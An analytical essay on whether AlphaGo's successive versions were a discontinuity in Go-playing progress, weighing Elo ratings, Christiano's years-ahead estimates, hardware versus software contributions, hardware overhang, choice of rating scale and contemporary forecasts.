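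| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | 3,739 | 595 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3–0 | 4,858 | 1,119 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 5,185 | 327 |

AlphaGo Fan's rating is higher than 2,890 because this version ran on many machines. *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans, so the best humans were rated somewhat below 3,700. AlphaGo Lee was only slightly above them, which is consistent with its losing a game. Fourteen months later, Master was more than a thousand points above the best humans.

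### What AlphaGo Zero left out

AlphaGo Zero was both stronger and simpler than its predecessors. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games. It used one network instead of two to predict both move probabilities and the winner. The network's input was the board positions from the last few moves and whose turn it was, without the hand-designed features that earlier versions used. To evaluate positions, the search relied on the network alone and no longer played fast games to the end.

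Training began with a network that played at random. For each move of a self-play game, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the current network. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen unaided, so its results could serve as the network's next lesson. Training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the network's prediction *v* of the actual result *z*. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities *p* match the probabilities *π* from the search. The last is a standard penalty on large values of the network's parameters *θ*. A better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats. A new version was used for the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best.

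The first AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. The version rated 5,185 had a larger network and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Without any search, its network was rated 3,055, close to the full AlphaGo Fan running on 176 graphics processors. Silver and colleagues also found that a more modern type of network added over 600 rating points and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

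AlphaGo Master was an intermediate design. It used AlphaGo Zero's type of network and training method, but it began by learning from human games and kept the hand-designed features and fast playouts.

### How many years ahead of the trend

Christiano estimated the size of the jump during the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. He first measured it in stones, using Grace's figure of one stone of improvement a year and putting the programs of 2012 at 4 to 5 amateur dan. From DeepMind's chart, he judged AlphaGo Fan to be four or five stones stronger four years later, with one of those stones due to more computing power. This was roughly the gain expected from the trend. The best humans were another stone or two above AlphaGo Fan, because professional ranks are close together. Christiano concluded that beating the best human was "really just not a big discontinuity".

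He thought this understated the achievement, because the program that beat Lee Sedol was an early prototype and still improving fast. He therefore also looked at the final system, which he judged to be about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo. After adjusting for computing power and inflated ratings, he estimated that it was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

Later the same day Christiano and colleagues returned to the question, and Christiano redid the sum in Elo points. He put the final system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012 and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

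- 3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress
- 16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead of trend

He thought that at least two of those years came from more powerful hardware during play, and that ratings from self-play exaggerate differences near the top. Correcting for both brought his estimate to between seven and nine years. His final guess, all things considered, was about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". He also conceded that he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level.

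Christiano mislabels two systems in his calculation. He calls the final one AlphaZero, but the paper he cites is about AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero is a later program that beat Stockfish at chess, and Silver (2018) tests it at Go against AlphaGo Lee and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. His "2012 system" is the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, whose rating of 1,929 is 3,256 points below AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, close to his figure of 3,200.

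The year programs first reached a rating of 1,929 matters more than which program did it. If the year was 2015, AlphaGo Zero's gain took two years instead of five, and its lead before corrections was 14 years. But the year could also be 2012, because Zen already had a rank of 6 dan then and Crazy Stone's rank was no higher in 2015. AI Impacts' method counts years of stagnation as elapsed time, so a stall from 2012 to 2015 would make the jump smaller.

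The next table applies Christiano's 200 points a year to each version, with both starting dates and without his corrections.

| Version | Points above Crazy Stone | Worth at the old rate | Years ahead, counting from 2012 | Years ahead, counting from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 1,215 | 6.1 years | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1,810 | 9.1 years | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | 2,929 | 14.6 years | 10.1 | 13.1 |
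| AlphaGo Zero | 3,256 | 16.3 years | 11.3 | 14.3 |

By the ten-year threshold used for chess, the program that beat Lee Sedol was not a discontinuity, counting from either date. Its lead was similar to that of Deep Blue, which was perhaps eight years ahead of the trend in desktop chess programs when it beat Kasparov. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero pass the threshold on both dates, though Master only just passes when counting from 2012. Christiano's corrected guess for the final system is ten years, exactly at the threshold. No advance in the chess record is clearly as large. In rating points, AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone is greater than the 1,871 points the Swedish list rose from 1984 to 2018.

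A small change in the assumed rate of progress can move AlphaGo Zero's lead from above ten years to below it. One stone a year is 230 points by DeepMind's conversion, and at that rate its lead since 2012 drops from 11.3 years to 9.2. The conflicting results of the 1990s allow a far wider range. If the best program was 6 kyu at the end of 1997, programs gained 11 ranks before Zen reached 6 dan in 2012, or about 180 points a year, which makes the lead 13 years. If the best program was 20 kyu, they gained 25 ranks, or about 400 points a year, which makes the lead only three years. Zen's steady climb on KGS is the best evidence available, and it supports a rate close to Christiano's.

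DeepMind also measured the differences between versions in handicap stones. David Silver gave the figures at the Ke Jie match, which Okun covered for the American Go Association. AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. At one stone a year, those ten stones equal ten years of progress, which would put Master only five and a half years ahead of trend counting from 2012, or eight and a half counting from 2015. Silver warned that these stones may not be equivalent to handicaps between humans.

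Finally, a discontinuity is supposed to be a single advance, but AlphaGo Zero's lead built up over four versions. Still assuming 200 points a year, none of the four steps amounts to ten years of progress. AlphaGo Fan was about six years ahead of Crazy Stone's trend, AlphaGo Lee added between two and three years, Master between four and five, and AlphaGo Zero about one. However, the sizes of these steps depend on when DeepMind chose to show its work. Rival programmers faced the whole gap, because they had none of these versions to build on until DeepMind published its methods.

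## How much of the progress was computing power

AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than any Go program before it. If hardware explains its lead, other groups could have made the same jump with enough money, and anyone who knew DeepMind's budget might have predicted it. If the neural networks explain the lead, a new method put one group years ahead of its rivals, which is closer to what people who expect a hard takeoff have in mind.

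### AlphaGo's hardware

A month after DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo's hardware should make people somewhat less impressed. The largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which are well suited to running neural networks. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and only one, Facebook's darkforest, that definitely used graphics processors (up to 64).

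DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware:

| Version | Graphics processors | Rating | Points above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | about 2,200 | about 270 |
| Standard single machine | 8 | 2,890 | 961 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 | 3,144 | 1,215 |

Hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. The smallest version ran on 48 ordinary processors, slightly more than Crazy Stone used. At 200 rating points a year, its lead over Crazy Stone equaled a little over a year of progress, compared with six years for the version that beat Fan Hui. Brundage concluded that comparing the full AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes up two states of the art, one for small teams with modest hardware and one for a large team with a huge cluster.

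The same tests are also evidence against his view. Most of the gain came from going from one graphics processor to eight, which fit in a single machine. That machine already had four-fifths of AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone, and the cluster added the last 254 points. Darkforest had reached only 5 dan with up to eight times as many graphics processors as that machine.

As further evidence for the method, Brundage wrote that AlphaGo outperformed all earlier programs even without tree search. DeepMind's 2016 results don't quite support this. Judging by its wins over the 2 dan program Pachi, the policy network alone was probably about 3 dan, well below Crazy Stone and Zen. The claim became true with AlphaGo Zero, whose network without search was rated over 1,100 Elo points above Crazy Stone.

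AlphaGo's later versions also needed less hardware to play. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, AlphaGo Lee used 48 of Google's specialised chips, while the much stronger AlphaGo Zero used four. By then, most of the added strength came from training, which had become very expensive. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates that the computing for AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments.

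### What more computing is worth

To separate hardware from software, researchers need to know how much a program gains from hardware alone. Grace collected experiments on this for the 2013 survey that is the source of the figure of one stone a year. In Go, doubling the number of simulations per move added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, and less with each further doubling. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was that doubling processor speed added 60 points. Grace concluded that hardware was responsible for roughly half of the progress in both games, but warned that the chess estimates were very noisy.

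Software mattered too. On the same hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best chess program of 2006. In a 2008 experiment in Go, a weak program called FatMan needed 1,024 simulations per move to play about as well as MoGo did with 64.

Thompson and colleagues compared ratings with computing power across many programs. Ten times the computing power went with 246 extra rating points in Go and 242 in chess, but the relationship was much looser in Go. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in rating among 31 chess programs, and only 49% among 104 observations of Go programs since 1990. A Go program's rating typically differed by about 400 points from the rating predicted from its computing power.

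Software was improving over the same years, so these percentages don't measure how much of the progress hardware caused. Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power did cause progress, because engineers in these fields run experiments to check that it helps. They acknowledge that chess after 1997 may be an exception, since computing had become cheap enough that programmers had less reason to check.

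They also found that the computing power used by Go programs had doubled every year since 1990. This fits Grace's estimate well. At 100 points per doubling, hardware would have accounted for about 100 of the 200 points a year that Go programs were gaining before AlphaGo.

We can use these figures to check Brundage's argument. AlphaGo's largest version had about 50 times as many ordinary processors as Crazy Stone, or fewer than six doublings. Crazy Stone would therefore have gained at most 600 points from them, and probably fewer, because programs spread over many machines benefit less from each doubling. It had no neural networks to run on AlphaGo's graphics processors. That leaves at least 600 of AlphaGo Fan's 1,215 points attributable to the method.

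At the old rate of 200 points a year, 600 points is three years of progress, half the original estimate of six. But the old rate also included gains from faster hardware, as it did for Rybka 3 in chess. If software contributed only 100 points a year, a 600-point gain from software is still worth six years. This result is rough because it depends on Grace's estimate that software accounts for half of progress, but it illustrates why it is misleading to subtract hardware gains from AlphaGo and not from the old rate.

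### Old chess engines on new computers

The most direct test would be to run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. In 2021 Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of this experiment in chess. His post, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, divides progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The third is hard to measure. Suppose a new engine can match an old one using 1% of an old computer's processing power, but the old engine needs 10,000 times a new computer's processing power to match the new engine on that computer. Much of the new software's advantage would then come from adaptation. Christiano wanted to know how fast software would improve if AI greatly increased the amount of research on it, and adaptation to bigger computers could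 make past research look more productive than it was.

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, first tried Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, against a recent version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times the computing power to play as well as the newer one. Good home computers became about eight times faster over the same period, and this speed-up raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points.

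The rating gap between the two versions was 379 points on a list that includes many engines, and 631 when Stockfish's developers tested versions against each other, a method that exaggerates differences. Hippke divided the 189 points gained from faster hardware by each gap and concluded that computing power explains 30–50% of the progress. This probably overstates the role of hardware, because both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware and so measure only software. The 189 points should be added to each gap to get the total progress. Hardware then supplied a third of the total (189 of 568 points), or less than a quarter if the larger gap is right. Counting doublings gives a similar answer, with three from faster computers and five from better software.

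All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that slower games would give similar results. The relative importance of hardware and software also depends on the level of play. Using Hippke's data, Christiano estimated that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand. Hardware had therefore improved more than software when measured at the 1995 level of play, but software looks far more important at the 2015 level, because an old engine cannot reach that strength with any practical amount of computing power.

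The benefit of better neural network software seems to depend on scale in a similar way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests many improvements to network design and finds that most help by the same modest factor at every scale. Together, these improve training efficiency by a factor of less than ten, which is under 10% of the total improvement when extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2025. Most of the total gain came from methods that help only when a great deal of computing power is used.

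### Training and search in Hex

AlphaGo's designers could use computing power for training or for search during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the effect of both in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them using about 700 million games. A program that plays perfectly on these boards set the top of the rating scale.

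On every board, models trained with too little computing power played no better than at random. Above a certain minimum, the best rating available for a given amount of training rose about 500 points with each tenfold increase in computing power, until play was perfect. Each step up in board size raised the minimum about fourfold and the computing power needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

Jones had wondered whether the curve would contain spikes, which might show that a model had suddenly grasped a key idea about the game, but it contained none. A player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time. The same thing happens if two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many, and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that training may work a bit like this, by giving a model more strategies to pick from, but says the matching win rates could be a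 coincidence. The smoothness could also be specific to Hex, whose rules are very simple.

Results from other games suggest that the relationship isn't specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar one in Connect Four and Pentago, with ratings rising in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a curve to Jones's data on search during play and accurately predicts results at larger amounts of compute. This tests the regularity of the Hex results but adds no new experiment.

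Jones also found that training could replace search, with ten times as much training allowing a model to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. AlphaGo Zero is a dramatic example of this tradeoff, since its network nearly matched AlphaGo Fan without searching at all. Comparing only the hardware used in a match would leave out most of the computation DeepMind used.

### How a purchase becomes a jump

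In chess, Go and Hex, rating rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power over wide ranges, though the games differ in how much strength ten times the computing adds. This relationship guarantees smooth progress over time only if computing power grows at a steady rate.

Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing adds *b* points, that the computing used in a field normally grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that software adds *s* points a year. A project that suddenly uses *k* times as much computing as the trend predicts is then ahead by

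years ahead = b log₁₀ k / (b log₁₀ g + s)

The computing power used by chess programs grew by 38% a year. If hardware were the only source of progress, a chess project with 25 times the expected computing power would be ten years ahead, enough for a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. If software contributed half the normal progress, the project would need about 625 times the expected computing power to get that far ahead. In Go, where computing power doubled every year, the corresponding figures are about a thousand and a million. The same multiple of expected computing power therefore produces a bigger jump in a field where computing power normally grows slowly.

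Such sudden increases do happen, because budgets can grow much faster than hardware improves. AI Impacts estimated that the cost of the largest AI experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, while the computing available per dollar took 10 to 16 years to rise tenfold. OpenAI also attributes the growth in computing used for training mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

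Brundage had the same problem checking his own predictions about Atari video games, where researchers score a program as a percentage of a professional game tester's performance. He had predicted that the best median score across the games would reach 300–500% by the end of 2017. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) counts the prediction as correct because a system called Ape-X reached 434%. But Ape-X used a lot of computing power. The best system he knew of with resources similar to those of 2016 had reached only 223%, so by that measure the prediction failed.

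When a developer gets a jump in performance by buying much more computing power, the change is still sudden for everyone who has to face the resulting system, but the developer can have more warning of it. Jones found that results on small Hex boards accurately predicted how much computing larger boards would need, so a developer could estimate what a large purchase of computing would achieve from a series of cheaper runs. Outsiders could not get that estimate from a trend in published results.

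### Hardware overhang

A *hardware overhang* is existing computing power that current software cannot use to perform better. It matters for takeoff because better software could then produce a large gain in ability without new machines.

In 2020, Hippke tested how well older computers could have played chess with newer software. He ran Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine without neural networks, at ever lower speeds and matched each speed to a computer of the past. On a typical 1997 desktop, it would have been rated about 3,000. On a 486 processor sold in 1994, it would still have been rated about 2,850, Kasparov's level. With the right software, an ordinary computer could have reached that level three years before Deep Blue and twelve years before desktop programs did.

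Hippke put the overhang at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The experiment slightly favours the modern engine because it had a gigabyte of memory, which 486s almost never had. The overhang also shrinks on very slow machines. Each halving of speed lowers Stockfish's rating by about 30 points near the top of its range and about 300 at the bottom, where even good software has too little computing power.

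Brundage described something similar in Go. He suggested that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap, because so much more hardware would have been available. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years earlier, the methods would probably not have produced a superhuman program.

One objection to the chess experiments is that a modern engine may run on an old computer even though nobody could have created it with old computers. One reply to Christiano's post points out that the strongest engines learn from enormous numbers of games against themselves, which would have been implausible on the hardware of 20 years before. Its example is KataGo, an open-source Go program that holds a 5 dan rank on the Online Go Server while running on a single processor core with only one simulation per move. Older engines could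 not reach that rank even on large clusters. The overhang in Go was enormous if we count only the computing used in play, but most of KataGo's skill comes from training, so the improvement owes much to the hardware that made training practical.

Thompson and colleagues treat processors as having become about 100 times better in the two decades between Deep Blue and AlphaGo. If chips cost about the same in both periods, AlphaGo Zero's $10 million of computing would have cost around $1 billion in 1997. This matters less for Stockfish 8, because people wrote its evaluation rules. Even so, Christiano asked experimenters to leave out any chess knowledge that took more computing to produce than people could have afforded at the time, since including it would overstate what human research had achieved.

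Christiano accepted that improving neural networks is different from improving tree search, but thought that one could still inform expectations about the other. If doubling the research effort doubled performance in several unrelated fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. This argument supports using chess as evidence about returns to research, but it does not show that a ten-year overhang is normal for systems that have to be trained.

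AlphaGo probably exploited a much more recent overhang. Go programmers had made almost no use of graphics processors, so DeepMind's networks put a large stock of existing hardware to a new use. But according to OpenAI, AI researchers rarely used these processors before 2012, and most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight of them. The means to train networks on many chips at once had become common only shortly before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

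## Whether the scale or the surprise creates the jump

AlphaGo was several years ahead of earlier Go programs, even after correcting for hardware. That lead is calculated by dividing AlphaGo's advantage in rating points by the number of points programs had been gaining per year, so measuring strength on a different scale could make it longer or shorter. People also call AlphaGo a jump because it surprised them, but steady progress can surprise anyone who hasn't looked at the trend.

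### Straight lines and exponentials

Elo ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, so a program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. The top rating on the Swedish chess list rose by 1,871 points from 1984 to 2018, roughly in a straight line. That increase multiplied the odds by 48,000, which is exponential growth of 37% a year.

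The computer scientist Ed Felten used a similar graph to argue against a hard takeoff. In January 2018 he wrote a series of posts for CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, about the claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Felten pointed out that chess ratings had risen almost linearly for over thirty years, while computing power and the quality of algorithms had both grown exponentially. Perhaps designing machines is like that too. If a machine's intelligence is *I*, and the rate at which it can improve itself grows only with the logarithm of *I*, then

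dI/dt = k log I

and intelligence after time *T* grows like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten did not claim to know that machine design has such poor returns. He found it very plausible, and thought that people who predict an explosion should have to explain why it would not.

Several readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In his reply, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepts the mathematics. He defines a rating called "ExpElo" by exponentiating the Elo rating. ExpElo predicts the same game results as Elo, but it uses the ratio of two ratings instead of their difference. On this scale, chess programs improved exponentially. Anyone can convert a linear measure into an exponential one this way, or the reverse, so Felten asks which measure is more natural. He chooses Elo because chess officials adopted it long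 before the argument about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into evenly spaced classes 200 points wide.

Sami Liedes, a reader, replied that we have only an ordering of players from worse to better, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but thought that other tasks have natural measures, such as the error rate in image recognition. A reader in the discussion of Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* questioned the straight line, and saw one big step at Deep Blue followed by a decade in which everyone else caught up.

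Felten's choice of scale matters a great deal to his conclusion. In the chess record, ten times the computing power went with about 242 extra Elo points, which multiplies an ExpElo rating by four. On that scale, playing strength grows as roughly the 0.6 power of computing power, not as its logarithm. Felten's equation then becomes

dI/dt = k I^0.6

and intelligence grows like T^2.5, far faster than T log T though still slower than an exponential. In Hex, twice the computing power gave odds of about two to one, so the power is close to one and the same reasoning leads to exponential growth. Chess ratings cannot settle which scale matches a machine's ability to design other machines.

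A jump is the same size in years whether it is measured in Elo or ExpElo, as long as the trend is converted too. Rybka 3 was 246 Elo points above a trend of 57 points a year, which put it 4.3 years ahead. In ExpElo, it was 4.1 times as strong as the trend predicted, and the trend grew 39% a year, which also put it 4.3 years ahead. A false jump appears only if someone draws a straight line through the ExpElo ratings. People have similar arguments about scale over apparent jumps in language-model benchmarks.

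### A ceiling can hide progress

Felten also expected chess ratings to level off soon, whichever scale people used. He imagined a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves, or one every two games if games last fifty moves. That player would play about half their games perfectly and score at least 25% against an opponent who never makes mistakes. Perfect play would therefore be rated at most about 200 Elo points higher.

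Ken Regan and others estimated that perfect chess play would have an Elo rating of around 3,600. Felten thought AlphaZero might be around 3,500. If so, it would already score 36% against a perfect player, and no later program could be rated more than 100 points higher, so even a brilliant new method would look like a minor improvement. Later ratings are a poor test of Regan's figure because rating lists differ from one another by hundreds of points.

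One of Felten's readers, a correspondence chess master, suggested directly measuring how far engines are from perfect play. Tables of perfect play exist for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so testers could have engines play these positions without the tables and count their mistakes. The result would not depend on the strength of the opponents, but it would cover only endgames.

### Stones, pawns and Elo points

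Handicap stones are a more awkward alternative to Elo than ExpElo is, because a stone's value in rating points can vary with skill level. Christiano measured progress in stones when he argued in 2021 that AlphaGo's first wins were close to the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had "found a hindsightful metric that made things look predictable again". He considered the rise from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years an enormous leap, and he doubted that the earlier programs had really been 5 dan, except perhaps under narrow test conditions. He asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps, and whether professional Go ranks are close together in Elo points or only in stones.

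Christiano used "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo, equal to the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks. He took its size, 230 points, from DeepMind's conversion, which he didn't entirely trust. He added that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody had designed it to make AlphaGo look predictable.

That is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, but it doesn't settle how professional ranks compare with amateur ones, which affects the size of the jump. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* assumes that a stone represents the same difference in strength at every level, and that a 9 dan professional is equal to an amateur 9 dan. On those assumptions, Zen was three stones behind the best humans when it reached 6 dan in 2012. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up in 2015.

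DeepMind's Elo ratings imply a much later date. They put the best humans about 1,750 points above Crazy Stone, or between seven and eight of Christiano's stones. At 200 points a year, programs that had Crazy Stone's rating in 2012 would have reached the best humans in about 2021. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, which was roughly on schedule measured in handicap stones but about five years early measured in Elo points. Professional ranks therefore seem much less compressed in Elo than in stones, unless DeepMind's ratings exaggerate the gap.

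The number of Elo points per handicap stone also varies in DeepMind's own figures. It is about 300 for AlphaGo Fan's four-stone advantage over earlier programs, about 200 for AlphaGo Lee's advantage over AlphaGo Fan, and about 370 for Master's advantage over AlphaGo Lee. Measuring in these stones instead of Elo points therefore nearly halves Master's lead over the trend since 2012.

Christiano didn't address the question about pawns. A strong player is better than a weak one at turning an extra pawn into a win, so a pawn probably offsets a larger rating gap at high levels. The fairly straight chess graph would then bend downwards if skill were measured in pawns.

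*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest rating over time on a public server where Go programs play each other, which gives a record independent of DeepMind's tests. On the full 19×19 board, progress was slow from 2006 to 2012, and ratings made a big jump in 2016, when programs with deep neural networks arrived. On the small 9×9 board, programs were very hard to improve. The server was offline from 2012 to 2015, so some of the 2016 jump may be ordinary progress made during those years. Even so, deep learning seems to have produced a sharp rise on a server open to anyone's programs, not only in DeepMind's private comparisons.

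### Playing against close relatives

Christiano thought that self-play ratings overstate differences between the strongest programs. A rating is supposed to predict results against any opponent in the pool, but the later AlphaGo versions had hardly any opponents of similar strength except each other. Each version had learned from games against near-copies of itself, so it was good at punishing the mistakes those copies make. Versions of one program also tend to agree about most positions, so the few disagreements decide the game, and the newer version usually gets them right. An unrelated opponent of the same strength would lead the game into other positions, where that advantage matters less.

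In chess, the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 was about two-thirds larger in the developers' own tests than on a list with many other engines. If the ratings of AlphaGo's later versions are inflated by the same proportion, but the 1,215-point gap between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan is not, AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone shrinks from 3,256 points to about 2,440. Its lead over the trend then falls from eleven years to about seven counting from 2012, or from fourteen to about ten counting from 2015. Applying a ratio from chess to Go is a guess, but the result is close to Christiano's corrected estimate of seven to nine years.

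Results against humans can't show how large the gap was. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against professionals, but a player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win all 60 about one time in twenty. A 95% chance corresponds to a lead of only about 500 Elo points. DeepMind's ratings put Master more than a thousand points above the best humans, and most of that lead is inferred from games between programs.

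A high average rating can also hide a serious weakness. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is rated far above any professional. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained another program purely to exploit KataGo's mistakes. It won the great majority of its games against KataGo, even though ordinary amateurs could beat it. Its most effective tactic was to let KataGo surround some of its stones, then surround KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo misjudged the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help during play.

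Amateurs beat the program built to attack KataGo, that program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. No scale that gives each player a single number can predict all three results. Strong players had similar success in 1998, when some gave Go programs handicaps of 25 stones or more and still won. A jump in average rating is thus weaker evidence about how a program performs against opponents who study it. DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so outsiders could not search it for such weaknesses.

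### A smooth curve inside DeepMind

AlphaGo may have looked sudden only because the public saw so few versions of it. One commenter on the takeoff debate granted that a graph of Elo ratings for Go inside DeepMind's London office from 2014 to 2018 would have been continuous, but saw this as a reason to dismiss the claim of smoothness. Someone who is free to choose the measure, group and period can always find a straight line afterwards, so finding one shows very little.

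This objection is fair against any curve chosen after the event, but it is weaker against the rate of one stone a year, which Grace had already published in 2013. DeepMind's internal graph also may not have been smooth. The policy and value networks each added hundreds of rating points, so the team may well have seen jumps when each network first worked.

Even if AlphaGo improved smoothly, only people who could see DeepMind's internal results would have had warning. Before the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind could measure the improvement by playing its current version against the one from October, while everyone else had to guess from the published paper.

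### What forecasters expected

Before the Lee match, CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, reported that nobody in AI had expected such progress for another ten years or so. The forecasts on record are much more varied. Brundage collected several from experts, and others come from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, websites where the public can enter probabilities for future events.

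| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Superhuman play in about 2015 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | About ten more years |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | A win over the world champion in about a decade, if the trend continued |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, poker AI researcher | Superhuman play in five years at most |
| Before news of the Fan Hui match | Metaculus users | 30% chance that a program beats a professional in 2016 |
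| After the news | Metaculus users | 90% on the same question |
| Just before the Lee match | Metaculus users | 64% chance that AlphaGo wins |
| Just before the Lee match | Good Judgment Open users | 65% chance that AlphaGo wins |

Yamashita extrapolated the trend and was off by one year. Brundage uses this to argue that simple models beat experts' intuitions. He also mentions that, about a year before AlphaGo's win became public, game AI experts at a gathering agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress.

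But Yamashita's success was partly luck. Brundage notes that the best programs' ranks had since stalled, so the same exercise in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Bostrom, who expected a decade, also used the trend. He assumed a rate of about one dan a year, which gives 2015 if the best humans were three stones ahead. If the gap was nearly nine years of progress, as DeepMind's Elo ratings imply, a decade was a reasonable extrapolation. Careful forecasters could disagree by six years or more because they measured the gap differently.

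The Metaculus figures seem to measure surprise directly. Adrian (2015) put the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* to the site's users on 22 December. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui by then, but DeepMind did not announce the win until late January. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) presents the rise from 30% to 90% as a record of how unlikely people had thought the event was.

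But the question covered only one year. If forecasters had given every year the same 30% chance, they would have put the chance of a win within five years at 83%, much like Bowling and unlike Coulom. They may also have been unusually optimistic, because DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, had already hinted at a breakthrough. The question was also only about beating a professional, which is much easier than beating the world's best player. The update shows that the timing surprised many people, but it is weak evidence about how far AlphaGo was above the trend.

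### Yudkowsky's 20%

Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo as a failure by superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. He recalled that they gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he hadn't disagreed. A commenter found that forecasts on both public sites had been near 65% since early February. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only the superforecasters, not everyone on the sites.

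At least one superforecaster was even more pessimistic, lowering their forecast from 10% to 5% in the comments on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), which drew 571 forecasters. The superforecaster argued that Lee was in a different class from Fan Hui, who had still won two informal games against AlphaGo. They also cited a professional commentator who thought AlphaGo would stop improving if it played mainly against itself. Finally, chess computers had taken nine years to get from their first win over an International Master to beating Kasparov, while AlphaGo had five months to improve. Another user replied that DeepMind would hardly have chosen such an early date and offered a million-dollar prize if it expected to lose, but the superforecaster did not want to read too much into that.

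One such comment can't establish what superforecasters as a group believed. Yudkowsky's figure is wrong for the public forecasts and unconfirmed for the smaller group. His defenders point out that the large update still happened, but earlier, when people heard about the Fan Hui match.

Go players were also doubtful. Uberdude (2016), in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1 but was very uncertain, because nobody outside DeepMind knew how much AlphaGo had improved since October. After AlphaGo won the first two games, opinion shifted too far in its favor. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* put the chance at 25%, and Lee won the fourth game.

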